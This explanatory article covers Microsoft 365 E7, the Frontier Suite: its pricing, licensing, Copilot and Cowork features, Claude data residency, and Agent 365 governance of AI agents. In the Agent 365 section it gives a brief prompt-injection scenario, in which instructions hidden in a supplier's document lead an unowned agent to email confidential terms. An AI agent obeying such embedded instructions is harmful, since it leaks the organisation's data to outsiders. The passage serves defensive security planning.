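# Microsoft 365 E7, the Frontier Suite: what it contains, what it costs and how it was received

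## Background: how Microsoft 365 is sold and what was announced in March 2026

Microsoft 365 E7 is Microsoft's top subscription tier of office software for large organisations. Microsoft announced it on 9 March 2026 as "the Frontier Suite" and has sold it since 1 May 2026 at a list price of $99 per user per month. It includes everything in E5, the previous top tier, and three products that customers can also buy separately: Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams; Agent 365, which IT departments use to register, monitor and secure AI agents; and the Entra Suite, for identity governance and network access. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision.

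On the same day, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for long office tasks that it built with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), users need a Copilot licence to use Cowork, and Microsoft charges for each task on top. E7's $99 price includes the licence but not the task charges.

### Seats, tiers and agreements

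Organisations buy Microsoft 365 by the seat, with one paid licence for each user. Microsoft defines the product as everything in Office 365 (Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, email and cloud storage) plus Windows, security, and device and identity management. Licensing School, a training firm, groups the plans into those for frontline workers, small and medium-sized businesses, and enterprises. The cheapest frontline plan, F1, has a list price of $3 per user per month.

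Each enterprise tier includes everything in the one below it. E3 contains the core applications, Windows and device management. According to Microsoft, E5 adds advanced security, voice and data analysis tools, including the Defender Suite for protection against attacks and the Purview Suite for data protection and compliance. *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available* (Miller, 2026) also distinguishes the two by audience, with E3 for office workers and E5 for the security and legal departments of the whole organisation.

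Microsoft launched E5 in 2015 and added no further enterprise tier until E7, a gap that Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 365 E7*, pointed out a week before the announcement. Customers took to E5 slowly. In 2022, the last time Microsoft gave a figure, 12% of its installed base had it, though Foley adds that uptake had quickened in the months before E7. (Foley and Miller both work for Directions on Microsoft, a firm that earns its money by advising customers on Microsoft licensing and negotiations, and its analysts write from the buyer's side of the table.)

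Customers can also buy add-ons, separately priced products that go on top of a base plan. Foley writes that in the years before E7, Microsoft tended to put new security, governance and collaboration features into add-ons for E5 rather than into the tiers themselves. Copilot was also an add-on, but Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) reports that new Copilot orders no longer require a qualifying Microsoft 365 plan and that existing customers can still renew the old add-on.

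Most large companies buy Microsoft 365 through an Enterprise Agreement. Microsoft's *Enterprise Agreement* sets a minimum of 500 users or devices (250 in the public sector) and a three-year commitment, payable in three annual instalments. Once a year, in what Microsoft calls the true-up, the customer counts the users and products it has added and pays for them at prices agreed in advance. It can also "step up" to a higher edition by paying the difference. Microsoft lists the right to reduce numbers each year only for the subscription form of the agreement.

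Customers renegotiate their price when the term ends and they renew. Large customers used to get an automatic volume discount. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Enterprise Agreement Explained in 2026*, Microsoft abolished those discounts for online services on 1 November 2025, effective from each customer's next renewal, so organisations of every size now start from list price and have to negotiate any reduction. Directions on Microsoft's *Deep Dive* warns that many agreements give the largest discount in the first year and shrink it at each anniversary, so the customer is used to a higher price by the next renewal.

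Microsoft's sales staff also use renewals to propose a higher tier. Kelley (2026), in *Reports of the EA's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, calls the renewal "still the main event", even though Microsoft has been telling customers that the Microsoft Customer Agreement will replace the Enterprise Agreement. Kelley adds that Microsoft's sales quotas for its 2027 fiscal year reward staff who move customers up to E5, E7 and Copilot.

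### Microsoft's position in January 2026

On its earnings call of 28 January 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats to organisations, the first time it had disclosed the number. It had more than 450 million paid commercial seats of Microsoft 365. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, calculated Copilot's share of those seats as 3.33%, more than two years after Copilot went on general sale in November 2023.

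That percentage counts seats, so Microsoft could still say in March that 90% of the Fortune 500 used Copilot. A company that has bought Copilot for a small part of its staff counts as a company that uses it. Paid seats had grown by more than 160% in a year, and the number of customers with over 35,000 seats had tripled. UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* reported that the total had passed 30 million by the following summer. In January, though, nearly all of Microsoft's business users still did not have Copilot, and in Foley's view discounts on the $30 list price had done little to change that.

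Microsoft's capital expenditure for the quarter was $37.5 billion, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, chiefly processors. At full list price, 15 million Copilot seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year. The comparison is rough, since Microsoft's computing capacity also serves customers of Azure, its cloud computing business, but it gives an idea of how much Microsoft had to recover from AI products.

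On the same call, Microsoft reported that commercial seats had grown by 6% in a year, mainly in the cheaper small-business and frontline plans, while Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue had grown by 17%. Revenue grew faster partly because each user brought in more, which Microsoft attributed mainly to E5 and Copilot. With few new office workers left to sign up, a more expensive tier for existing ones was an obvious next step. If a further 1% of those 450 million seats took Copilot at list price, Microsoft would gain about $1.6 billion a year.

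Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen by more than 14% since Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its own agent for office work, in mid-January. Kahn connects the March announcement with a fear that AI agents will reduce companies' need for conventional business software. But Microsoft's January results came out in the same period, and Windows Central's *A new Microsoft 365 "E7" tier could cost up to $99* describes investors who were disappointed by growth in Azure and Microsoft 365 and worried by the cost of AI infrastructure. Neither article separates the two effects, so the fall cannot be attributed to Claude Cowork alone.

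Selling by the seat also carried a slower risk, because customers may employ fewer people and need fewer seats if agents take over office work. TechRadar's *Microsoft is reportedly planning a new 365 tier* presented the rumoured E7 as a way to maintain subscription revenue while the number of human users declines.

### The announcement of 9 March

Business Insider reported the bundle on 27 February, citing two sources, according to Digital Today. Early accounts gave the correct price, $99, but also said that Microsoft was considering charges based on consumption. On 2 March Foley heard much the same, that Microsoft might combine a fee per user with a fee for use. Two days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a Morgan Stanley conference that he expected the industry to end up with "subscriptions with some limits of usage plus a meter", whether the user is a person or an agent.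 Foley (2026) quotes the remark in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month*.

On 9 March, Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* introduced Wave 3, a version of Copilot that carries out tasks as well as answering requests. Wave 3 included Copilot Cowork, which was then being tested with a limited set of customers. Microsoft announced the same day that Agent 365 and E7 would go on sale on 1 May. E7 launched with a simple per-user fee, and the usage-based charge that Nadella had spoken of was introduced in June for Cowork.

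E7 has four parts.

| Part | What it is | On general sale since |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | The previous top tier: office applications, Windows, advanced security and compliance | 2015 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | AI assistant in the office applications and in chat | November 2023 |
| Agent 365 | Registration, monitoring and security for AI agents | May 2026 |
| Microsoft Entra Suite | Identity governance and network access | July 2024 |

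Miller points out that only Agent 365 was new. Microsoft's announcements also mention "advanced Defender, Intune and Purview security capabilities", which are part of E5 and not a fifth component of E7, according to the product announcement. Microsoft sells E7 with or without Teams, its meeting and chat application.

Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, made Microsoft's official case for the suite in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. He argues that companies have had enough of AI experiments and want results. To get them, they need AI that draws on their own emails, files and meetings ("intelligence"), which Copilot provides, and a way to monitor and secure the agents they deploy ("trust"), which Agent 365 provides. Customers had told Microsoft that "E5 alone is no longer enough" and that they wanted one product instead of having to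 combine several.

Agents were certainly multiplying, but the claim that customers had outgrown E5 is harder to believe. Althoff reports tens of millions of agents in the Agent 365 registry after two months of preview, and more than 500,000 inside Microsoft. But he also reports that Microsoft's own agents produced some 65,000 responses a day for employees, about one for every eight agents, so many must have done little or nothing on a given day. The post also cites a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, from a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research firm IDC. Althoff does not say how many customers had outgrown E5. Such customers may well exist, especially among the largest companies, but the January figures do not suggest broad demand for more AI at a higher price.

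Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, said that demand for the AI tools had prompted the bundle, and that combining them makes them easier for customers to buy and deploy and "much easier for us to sell". His comments appeared in a Bloomberg story that The Star ran as *Microsoft launches new US$99 per month AI-focused software bundle*. He also defended the per-user fee to Kahn, saying that customers want it for now, even if they may not always. Holmes, in *Microsoft Doubles Down on Seat-Based Pricing For AI*, interpreted the launch as a bet that subscriptions will survive the arrival of agents that work around the clock, and that customers will accept rising prices.

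### The Frontier Suite and the Frontier program

Microsoft uses the word "Frontier" for two unrelated offers, which the press soon confused. The Frontier Suite is E7, a paid product. The Frontier program gives customers early access to unfinished features. Kahn wrote that Cowork would become available in March through a "Frontier Worker product suite", and then used nearly the same name for E7. But Microsoft announced that Cowork would come through the Frontier program. E7 was not on sale until May, so Cowork could hardly have come through it in March.

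The Frontier program has since become more separate from E7. It used to require a Copilot licence. Topedia Blog's *Frontier access now includes Microsoft Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint* (2026) reports that Microsoft has dropped this condition, added the program's setting to every tenant (an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud), and now uses the program to preview ordinary features as well as AI ones. Enrolment is optional, and each organisation decides which users take part. A company can therefore join the program without any E7 licences, and one that buys E7 can keep its staff out of the program.

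### From the launch to the July price rise

Customers in the Frontier program could use Cowork from 30 March. E7 and Agent 365 went on sale on 1 May, two months before the end of Microsoft's fiscal year, and Miller took the date as a sign that Microsoft meant to push the bundle hard from the start. On 16 June, Microsoft released Cowork to all Copilot customers and began to bill for its use, with a grace period until 1 July for organisations that had already tried it. In July, Directions on Microsoft (2026) described these charges as a second layer of cost, which user-based Copilot licences do not cover. Microsoft scheduled G7, the government version of the bundle, for 1 October for the first group of government customers. Universities and schools still had no date in late September.

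On 1 July the list price of E5 rose from $57 to $60 and that of E3 from $36 to $39. Microsoft had announced the increase on 4 December 2025, three months before E7, and it was not directly related to the bundle. It applied to most of the Microsoft 365 range, but not to Copilot. Microsoft (2026) stated that existing customers keep their current price until they renew. An organisation that signed a three-year agreement in June 2026 may therefore pay the old price for E5 until 2029, while one whose agreement ran out a month later was already choosing between E5 at the new price and E7.

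## What the Copilot part of the bundle does and which models run it

Of the four products in E7, Microsoft 365 Copilot is the one that most employees will use directly. Earlier versions mainly answered requests, and users often had to move the results between applications themselves. Wave 3, the March 2026 version, does much of that work for them.

### What Wave 3 changed

In Word, Copilot now works in the document itself and can turn rough text into a polished draft when asked. In Excel it writes working formulas, in PowerPoint it builds slides from the company's own layouts and brand kit, and in Outlook it drafts and revises emails. The user can review and undo each change. Microsoft called these functions "Agent Mode" during testing but dropped the name in March, explaining that they had become the way Copilot worked rather than a separate mode.

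Users can also ask Copilot in chat to create a spreadsheet or presentation, schedule a meeting or send an email. Programs from other companies, including Adobe, Monday.com and Figma, can appear inside the chat window. Employees can make simple agents with Agent Builder, and IT departments use Copilot Studio for more complex ones, such as agents that handle procurement or the onboarding of new staff.

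Copilot relies on Work IQ, software that finds relevant material in the user's emails, files, meetings and chats. Someone who asks for a project summary does not have to attach the files, since Copilot can look for them. Copilot applies the permissions the company has already set, and it does not process a document if a sensitivity label forbids extracting its content. The protection depends on the company setting permissions correctly. If somebody has shared a salary list with the whole company by mistake, Copilot may use it to answer any employee's question.

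Much of Wave 3 was unfinished when Microsoft announced it. The table compares Wave 3's status in March with Microsoft's Copilot roadmap and launch announcements up to its Ignite conference in November.

| Feature | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing in Word and Excel | General release | General release |
| Editing in PowerPoint and Outlook | Gradual release over the following months | New Outlook functions announced in April; brand kits and skills in PowerPoint since September |
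| Creating Office files from chat | Moving to general release | General release, with editing inside the Copilot app |
| Claude models in chat | Early access (Frontier program) | Available if the administrator allows Anthropic's models |
| Copilot Cowork | Test with selected customers | General release since 16 June |
| Code | – | Early access from the end of September, with wider release to follow |
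| Autopilot | – | Early access for eligible customers |

Code and Autopilot are part of a new Copilot app that Microsoft presented in September. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app*, reproduces Spataro's description of it. The starting page, Home, combines Chat and Cowork, and users can edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in the app. Code builds small programs, such as trackers and dashboards, from a plain-language description. Autopilot is a personal agent that keeps working towards a goal the user sets. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported that Home, too, would go to the Frontier program first.

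Spataro also wrote that Copilot would soon send each request to Chat, Cowork or Code, so users would no longer have to choose a mode. This could affect an E7 customer's bill, because Cowork tasks cost extra, unlike everyday chat.

### A Cowork task from request to finished files

Microsoft used preparing for a customer meeting as one example when it introduced Cowork. VentureBeat (2026) describes the process as of March, and Microsoft's release log, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), covers additions up to late August.

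An account manager with a customer meeting next week can ask Cowork for a briefing, an analysis of the figures, a presentation and time in the calendar to prepare. The default setting, Auto, chooses the model. The manager can set an effort level from Light to Max. The default is Medium, and higher levels take longer and cost more.

Cowork turns the request into a plan with several steps. It then uses Work IQ to gather the email thread with the customer, messages and notes from earlier meetings, and the relevant files. If the company has installed plugins, Cowork can also fetch data from other systems, such as the customer's sales record from Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, or market data from the London Stock Exchange Group.

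The model acts by making tool calls, which are instructions to other software to do one specific thing, such as search a mailbox, create a workbook or add an appointment. It uses the result of each call to decide on the next. The task runs in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud and can take minutes or hours. Meanwhile, the manager can do other work or have a dozen such tasks running at once.

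The manager can follow the task's progress, give new instructions or stop it. Cowork prompts the manager to clarify unclear requests and to approve changes, such as moving an appointment, before it makes them. It produces a briefing document, a supporting analysis and a slide deck, all saved in Microsoft 365, where colleagues can open them. Microsoft classes a task of this size as medium and charges up to $7 for it, according to Millward's *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (2026).

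Over the summer Microsoft added tasks that start automatically. A user can tell Cowork to act whenever a certain customer writes about a renewal, or whenever a colleague mentions the user in a particular Teams channel. By default Cowork prepares a draft and waits for approval, but the user can relax this requirement for each trigger. Since Cowork acts with the user's identity and permissions, any mistake it makes without approval may reach a customer in the user's name.

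Cowork's prompts, responses and files go through Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, which keeps an audit log so that companies can trace what happened, and makes the material searchable for legal inquiries. When Cowork went on general release in June, it still lacked data loss prevention, an important control that stops confidential information from going where it should not. Microsoft listed it as "coming soon".

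### How it differs from Claude Cowork

Copilot Cowork at first closely resembled Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Spataro told Kahn that it used the same Claude model and the same "agentic harness", the software that lets the model use tools and limits what it may do. The main difference was that Copilot Cowork runs in the customer's tenant in Microsoft's cloud, whereas Claude Cowork, as VentureBeat described it in March, is an application for Mac and Windows that works in folders the user gives it access to.

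Spataro called the decision to keep the work off users' own machines "a feature, not a bug". He described Claude Cowork as "a fantastic tool" but argued that it had no access to company data in the cloud and raised security concerns when many employees used it. Microsoft adds that its own approach leaves no files on laptops and lets a task continue when the laptop is off. An IT department also keeps its existing identity and compliance rules, whereas with a local agent each employee decides which folders to share. VentureBeat expected IT departments to approve the Microsoft version far more readily for that reason.

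A local agent has advantages too, because it can read, change and create files directly on the user's disk and does not depend on Microsoft 365. Claude Cowork also connected to Google Drive, Slack, DocuSign and Salesforce, and anyone could use it with a $20 monthly subscription. VentureBeat thought it would suit creative agencies, research teams and law firms with specialised software, as well as smaller companies that had never standardised on Microsoft's products.

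The two products have since become more alike, which weakens part of Spataro's case. When Microsoft compared their costs in June, it tested Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector, so by then Claude Cowork could reach at least some of the company data he said it lacked. Copilot Cowork now does some work locally. It can operate websites through the Edge browser on the user's computer, for example to download an invoice from a supplier's portal, but the computer must stay awake until the task is done. Microsoft also converts plugins made for Claude into its own format. The remaining difference is mostly between Copilot Cowork's central control and Claude Cowork's direct access to local files.

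The quality of their work is harder to compare. Microsoft's June comparison covered 125 test runs on 12 prompts, with both products using Claude Opus 4.8, but it measured only cost. Microsoft wrote that Cowork had "among the highest user satisfaction" of its Copilot products but gave no figure. Neither the release announcement nor the release log includes an error rate or any other measure of whether the finished documents are correct.

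In a separate paper, Microsoft researchers found that AI degrades documents over longer workflows, and called language models "unreliable delegates". They did not test Cowork, but Cowork is meant for long workflows with documents. A company considering E7 could therefore try Cowork on a few dozen past tasks with known answers and count the errors before sending its results to customers.

### Which models do the work

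Microsoft first built Copilot entirely on OpenAI's models. In September 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.1 as an option in Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes long reports from the web and a user's own files, and offered two Claude models in Copilot Studio (Microsoft, 2025). In March 2026, Microsoft made Claude available in ordinary Copilot chat to customers in the Frontier program. The list of available models changed quickly after that.

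| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 April | GPT-5.5 Thinking arrives in Copilot |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 16 June | Cowork goes on general release with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.5 is in early access |
| 2 July | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6, which becomes the preferred model |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Microsoft announces Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol |
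| 11 November | Claude Fable 5.2 |

According to Quartz (2026), GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, chat and Cowork. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* described this as a reversal, saying Microsoft had made Claude the default in several of the same applications two months earlier. But Berry (2026) of Directions on Microsoft wrote in June, in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, that Claude did not replace OpenAI's models as Copilot's default. The disagreement may come partly from two meanings of "default". Microsoft had switched Claude on by default for many customers, which makes it available but does not necessarily make it the model that answers when a user hasn't chosen one.

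Users see different lists of models in different places. Menard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*, noticed on 7 July that the GPT model names had disappeared from chat, leaving Auto, "Quick response", "Think deeper" and, for some users, Opus. Later in the year, Office Watch's *Claude’s Opus 5 model in Microsoft 365 apps* showed a menu with two GPT and three Claude models, while Word and PowerPoint still lacked Opus 5. In Copilot Studio, whoever builds an agent chooses its model.

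Most people will leave the setting on Auto. Microsoft said in September that Auto weighs accuracy, speed and cost, according to Millward. In June, Microsoft said that Auto in Cowork chose Anthropic's models for visual work such as slides and OpenAI's for in-depth research with citations. A badge in the conversation shows which model produced each response.

Some features use two models on the same task. In Microsoft's demonstration of Researcher, the Auto option had one model plan the work and write a first draft, then a second model review and refine it. Users can also select GPT or Claude alone. Cowork has had a similar option that uses two Claude models. The cheaper Sonnet does the work, and Opus checks it for accuracy and completeness. Microsoft recommends this option for important documents.

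Microsoft saves money when Auto chooses a cheaper model, because for everyday work under the Copilot licence the customer pays a fixed fee and Microsoft bears the cost of running the model. Microsoft argues that users lose nothing, since a more capable model would not improve a simple summary. That is plausible for summaries, but Microsoft also decides which tasks are simple. Users can choose certain models themselves, including GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5, within limits that Microsoft says most people never reach. Those who do reach them can switch to Auto at no extra cost or pay for further use.

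Microsoft is also developing its own models, which Directions on Microsoft believes are meant to be the cheaper option across the Copilot products. For Cowork, Microsoft promised Cowork 1, a model trained for everyday tasks at "substantially lower cost". In June it was due "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear by name in the launch announcements on Microsoft's roadmap up to 17 November. Budgeting for it is risky until Microsoft confirms the release.

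The frequent model changes also make tests of Copilot go out of date. Microsoft's roadmap lists ten announcements of new models between 27 April and 11 November. A company that tries Copilot before buying E7 should record which models it tested, because its employees may be using different ones by the time the licences start.

### What happens to data sent to Anthropic's models

Anthropic is a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under its supervision. Customers who wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's own terms until Microsoft ended that arrangement on 7 January 2026. Since then, Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement have applied, along with its promise to defend customers against copyright claims over what Copilot produces. Lamanna, who runs Microsoft's Copilot and agents business, writes in *Bringing Claude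 models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that customer data is not used to train foundation models.

These terms do not keep the data in Microsoft's data centres. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, wrote in January that Anthropic processed the data mostly in centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and warned customers with regulatory or data residency requirements. He reported in June that the data was still leaving Azure. The contract will be enough for many companies, but a bank or public authority that must keep data in a particular region also has to know where it is processed.

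This matters most in Europe at the moment. Microsoft promises to store and process data for customers in the EU and EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) inside what it calls the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft switched Claude on in January for most commercial customers elsewhere, but left it off by default in these countries and the UK because it was outside that boundary. That default changes on 9 December 2026.

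| Customer's region | Default before 9 December | Default from 9 December | Where Anthropic's models process the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Off, with exceptions in the Office applications | On | Inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026 |
| UK | Off, with exceptions in the Office applications | On | United States |
| Most other commercial customers | On since January | On | Mostly outside Azure |

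The exceptions come from a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. According to Microsoft, it was on by default for EU, EFTA and UK tenants created after 25 March 2026, while older tenants had to check their default. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice to administrators saying that, with the default setting, Claude would process data from Excel and PowerPoint outside the EU boundary from 4 May. Some European companies may therefore have sent data to Claude for months while believing it was off.

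The December change could catch others by surprise. On 5 November, Lamanna wrote that the main setting was off by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could turn it on. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn it on for every organisation that had made no choice, but leave it off where an administrator had explicitly disabled it. The setting could also come on before Claude moves into the EU boundary, because the new default takes effect on 9 December and Microsoft has promised the move only by the end of the year. A company that needs its data processed within the boundary should keep Claude off until Microsoft confirms that the processing has moved.

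UK customers get the new default, but the EU boundary does not cover the UK and Anthropic processes their data in the United States, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*. At the beginning of 2026, Microsoft did not offer Claude in its US government clouds because the models lacked FedRAMP certification, the American security approval for cloud services.

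Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have different terms. Anthropic itself stores the data, usually for up to 30 days, and Microsoft's customer agreement and data protection commitments do not apply to that data. These models are off by default everywhere, and the December change does not affect them. An administrator has to allow them through a separate setting, and a company's lawyers should review Anthropic's terms first.

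The switch for the other Claude models is in the Copilot settings of the Microsoft 365 admin center, under "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". From 9 December, administrators can enable them for all users, no users, or specific users and groups. The option that limited Claude to the Office applications will disappear. Administrators can also turn off individual models, and Copilot Studio has further controls. Cowork has a separate switch, which was off by default at release.

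Microsoft warns that some features won't work if Claude is turned off. In June these included Cowork, which ran only on Anthropic's models for customers outside the Frontier program. GPT-5.6 has been available as an alternative since July. But Quartz reported that Microsoft would use GPT-5.6 partly through OpenAI's own interface, so a company that avoids Claude because of where its data goes would also need to ask Microsoft where the data goes with OpenAI's models.

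## What Agent 365 and the Entra Suite add

Agent 365 and the Entra Suite are the two smaller additions to E5. Unlike Copilot, they mainly serve the IT and security staff who decide what agents and people are allowed to access.

### Agents that nobody has listed

Besides the agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, a company may have others that its developers built in Microsoft Foundry or on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Each agent has its own permissions and data sources. Without a central list, a security team can't tell which agents are active, who made them, what data they read or whether anyone approved them. Microsoft's *AI 001* compares this to shadow IT, the software that staff use without their IT department's knowledge.

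The risks that Microsoft says Agent 365 is meant to reduce include excessive permissions, misused tools, missing authentication and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads. For example, an employee in purchasing might build an agent to read supplier contracts and email renewal reminders, then leave the company. The agent would keep its access to the contracts, but nobody would be responsible for it. If a supplier then hid instructions in a document the agent reads, the agent might email confidential terms to an outsider.

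Organisations have a lot of agents. Althoff reported tens of millions in the registry in March. On its 29 July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 40 million across tens of thousands of companies, an average of roughly 400 to 4,000 each. By 17 November the total had passed 50 million, Microsoft (2026) announced at its Ignite conference. These totals do not measure sales of Agent 365 because, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026), every customer with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets the registry free, and the registry also lists Microsoft's own agents.

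### One agent, from approval to deletion

*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes each function of the product as of its release on 1 May. If the purchasing employee had built the agent in Copilot Studio, it would pass through Agent 365 roughly as follows.

The employee submits the agent for publication, and it appears as a request in the registry in the Microsoft 365 admin center. An administrator checks what the agent can do, which data and permissions it has and whether it meets the company's security rules, then publishes or rejects it. A policy template lets the administrator apply a set of existing rules from Entra, Purview, Defender and SharePoint at once. The administrator can also restrict the agent to the purchasing department.

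Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-in, gives the agent its own account, called an Entra Agent ID. It has an identifier and a display name, like an employee's account, but no password or other credentials. Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that the agent relies on a "blueprint" to obtain access tokens, the digital passes that other services accept. The account can also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent, who decides what it can access and how long it should exist.

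An agent's access depends on whose permissions it uses. An agent that organises an employee's inbox has delegated access, meaning it uses that employee's permissions. An agent that sorts support tickets by itself has its own access. The purchasing agent runs unattended, so it would probably have its own access too. The administrator can assign it an access package, a defined set of permissions that might cover only the contracts folder.

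Conditional Access, which companies already use to check employees' sign-ins, then evaluates the context and risk when the agent tries to access a resource, and can block it if the agent's account appears compromised. By May, Microsoft had finished this function for delegated access, but it was still in preview for agents with their own access, which need it most. Administrators can also allow or block particular tools for all agents in the tenant.

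Purview applies the company's data rules. It can stop the agent from emailing a confidential file to a supplier, or from using files with certain sensitivity labels as source material. It also sets how long the company keeps the agent's conversations. Lawyers can search these conversations or place them under legal hold. Purview's insider-risk function, which companies use to spot employees who take data, treats the agent as another identity and raises an alert if its data access is unusual.

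Defender monitors what the agent does with its tools. If the agent starts to misuse its email tool, Defender can block the attempt and alert the security team. The team can also search for weaknesses before anything happens. Pozin and Baroudi give the example of an agent whose tools run with its maker's credentials, which may give other users access that only the maker should have. Defender's functions for agents were all in preview in May.

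When the employee leaves, a rule can reassign agents left without an owner to the former owner's manager, as *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (2026) demonstrates. The rule covers only agents created in Agent Builder, so an administrator would have to reassign the purchasing agent, which was created in Copilot Studio, by hand.

When the company no longer needs the agent, the administrator deletes it. Microsoft warns that this also deletes the agent's files and cannot be undone. The deletion can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, during which users may still see the agent but can't use it.

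### Agents from outside Microsoft

Agent 365 also covers agents that run on other companies' platforms, but how much it can do with them depends on where they come from.

| Origin of the agent | What it needs | What Agent 365 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft partners, such as Zendesk, Egnyte and n8n | Nothing from the customer, because the supplier has done the integration | Monitoring, governance and security |
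| The company's own code, on any platform | The Agent 365 SDK, a set of software components that developers build into the agent | Identity, monitoring, security and controlled access to Microsoft 365 |
| Supported platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock and Salesforce Agentforce | A connection between the platform and Agent 365, with no change to the agent | Entry in the registry and an Entra Agent ID; further functions vary by platform |
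| Programs on employees' computers, such as OpenClaw | A Windows computer with Defender and Intune, Microsoft's device management software | Detection and blocking |

In May, Agent 365 connected only to Amazon's and Google's platforms. It could list the agents there, and the first action it supported was deleting them. In November, Microsoft began automatically giving agents on connected platforms an Entra Agent ID, which lets administrators apply access rules to them and revoke their access. The platforms include Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, SAP, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. The feature is still in preview, and Microsoft expects to complete the rollout in December.

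These connections reduce a problem that Miller (2025) pointed out in *Agent 365*, a report last updated in June 2026: many agents would not work with the product unless somebody modified them. They don't help with an agent that a company wrote itself and runs on an unsupported platform. Even for supported platforms, the registry may show less about an outside agent than about one from Copilot Studio, because the available details depend on where and how the agent was built.

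Early users also had to redo some of their work because Microsoft replaced the interface developers used to register agents. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through the old interface would stop working after 15 June.

### Existing products, extended to agents

Miller describes Agent 365 as a collection of loosely coupled features from Entra, Purview, Defender and other Microsoft 365 services. *License to Thrill... Meet Agent 365*, a hands-on review in Virtualization Review, found these features spread across the portals that administrators already use for those products. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Is the New Agent 365 Worth $99?* notes that Microsoft already offered some of the same controls, such as expiry dates and warnings about missing owners, for Teams and SharePoint sites but not for agents.

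This design helps companies that already run Microsoft's security products, because their staff can keep the tools and rules they know. It also makes Agent 365 depend on those products. Without E5, Defender does not detect agents on employees' computers and Intune cannot block OpenClaw. Microsoft therefore sells Agent 365 to large organisations only for users who have E5, or both the Defender Suite and the Purview Suite. E7 buyers meet this condition automatically.

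Customer data also moves between the services involved. Under the contract terms in Microsoft's *Agent 365*, the customer is responsible for checking that these data flows meet its own compliance requirements.

Some Agent 365 functions cost nothing extra, including the registry, agent identities, basic usage figures, and the ability to publish, block or delete an agent. The paid licence adds features such as connections to outside platforms, access rules, policy templates, data loss prevention and threat detection. Microsoft lists audit logs and legal search as both free and paid, so a company that needs them may need to ask which parts are free.

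Gartner, the research firm, questioned whether the paid functions were worth $15 per user per month. TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques* quotes its report of 9 March, which called Agent 365 "more like a work in progress" than a clearly defined product. Gartner had not seen enough new or dedicated functionality to justify the price, though it expected this to change as the product matured. It made several specific complaints:

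- Many features were unfinished or repeated figures from other Microsoft dashboards.
- Administrators had to act on alerts by hand, which would not work with large numbers of agents.
- Agents created before Entra could register them had no Agent ID, and customers had to build them again to get one.
- Some outside suppliers would probably not want to leave the security of their agents to Microsoft.

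Microsoft did not respond to these points. Its press representatives only pointed to Gartner's statement that it would reassess the product as it developed. Other analysts were more positive, at least about the idea. Will McKeon-White of Forrester called the functions a smart enhancement that organisations building on Copilot agents "desperately needed".

Gartner's complaint about outside suppliers is much weaker now, given the platforms Microsoft supports. Its complaint about manual work still holds in part. Defender can now block some actions as they happen, but in May Microsoft had only two kinds of standard rule ready, one to deploy its own agents and one to reassign agents without owners. By October its product page also advertised rules that expire inactive agents and block risky ones.

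November's other additions, all previews, included a continuously updated risk rating for each agent, a way to manage agents across several tenants, and an analysis of what AI costs and returns. A week before Ignite, Microsoft (2026) began to describe Agent 365 as an "AI observability platform" instead of a control plane for agents. The product covers far more than it did when Gartner looked at it, but part of what customers pay for today is still unfinished.

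### Who needs an Agent 365 licence

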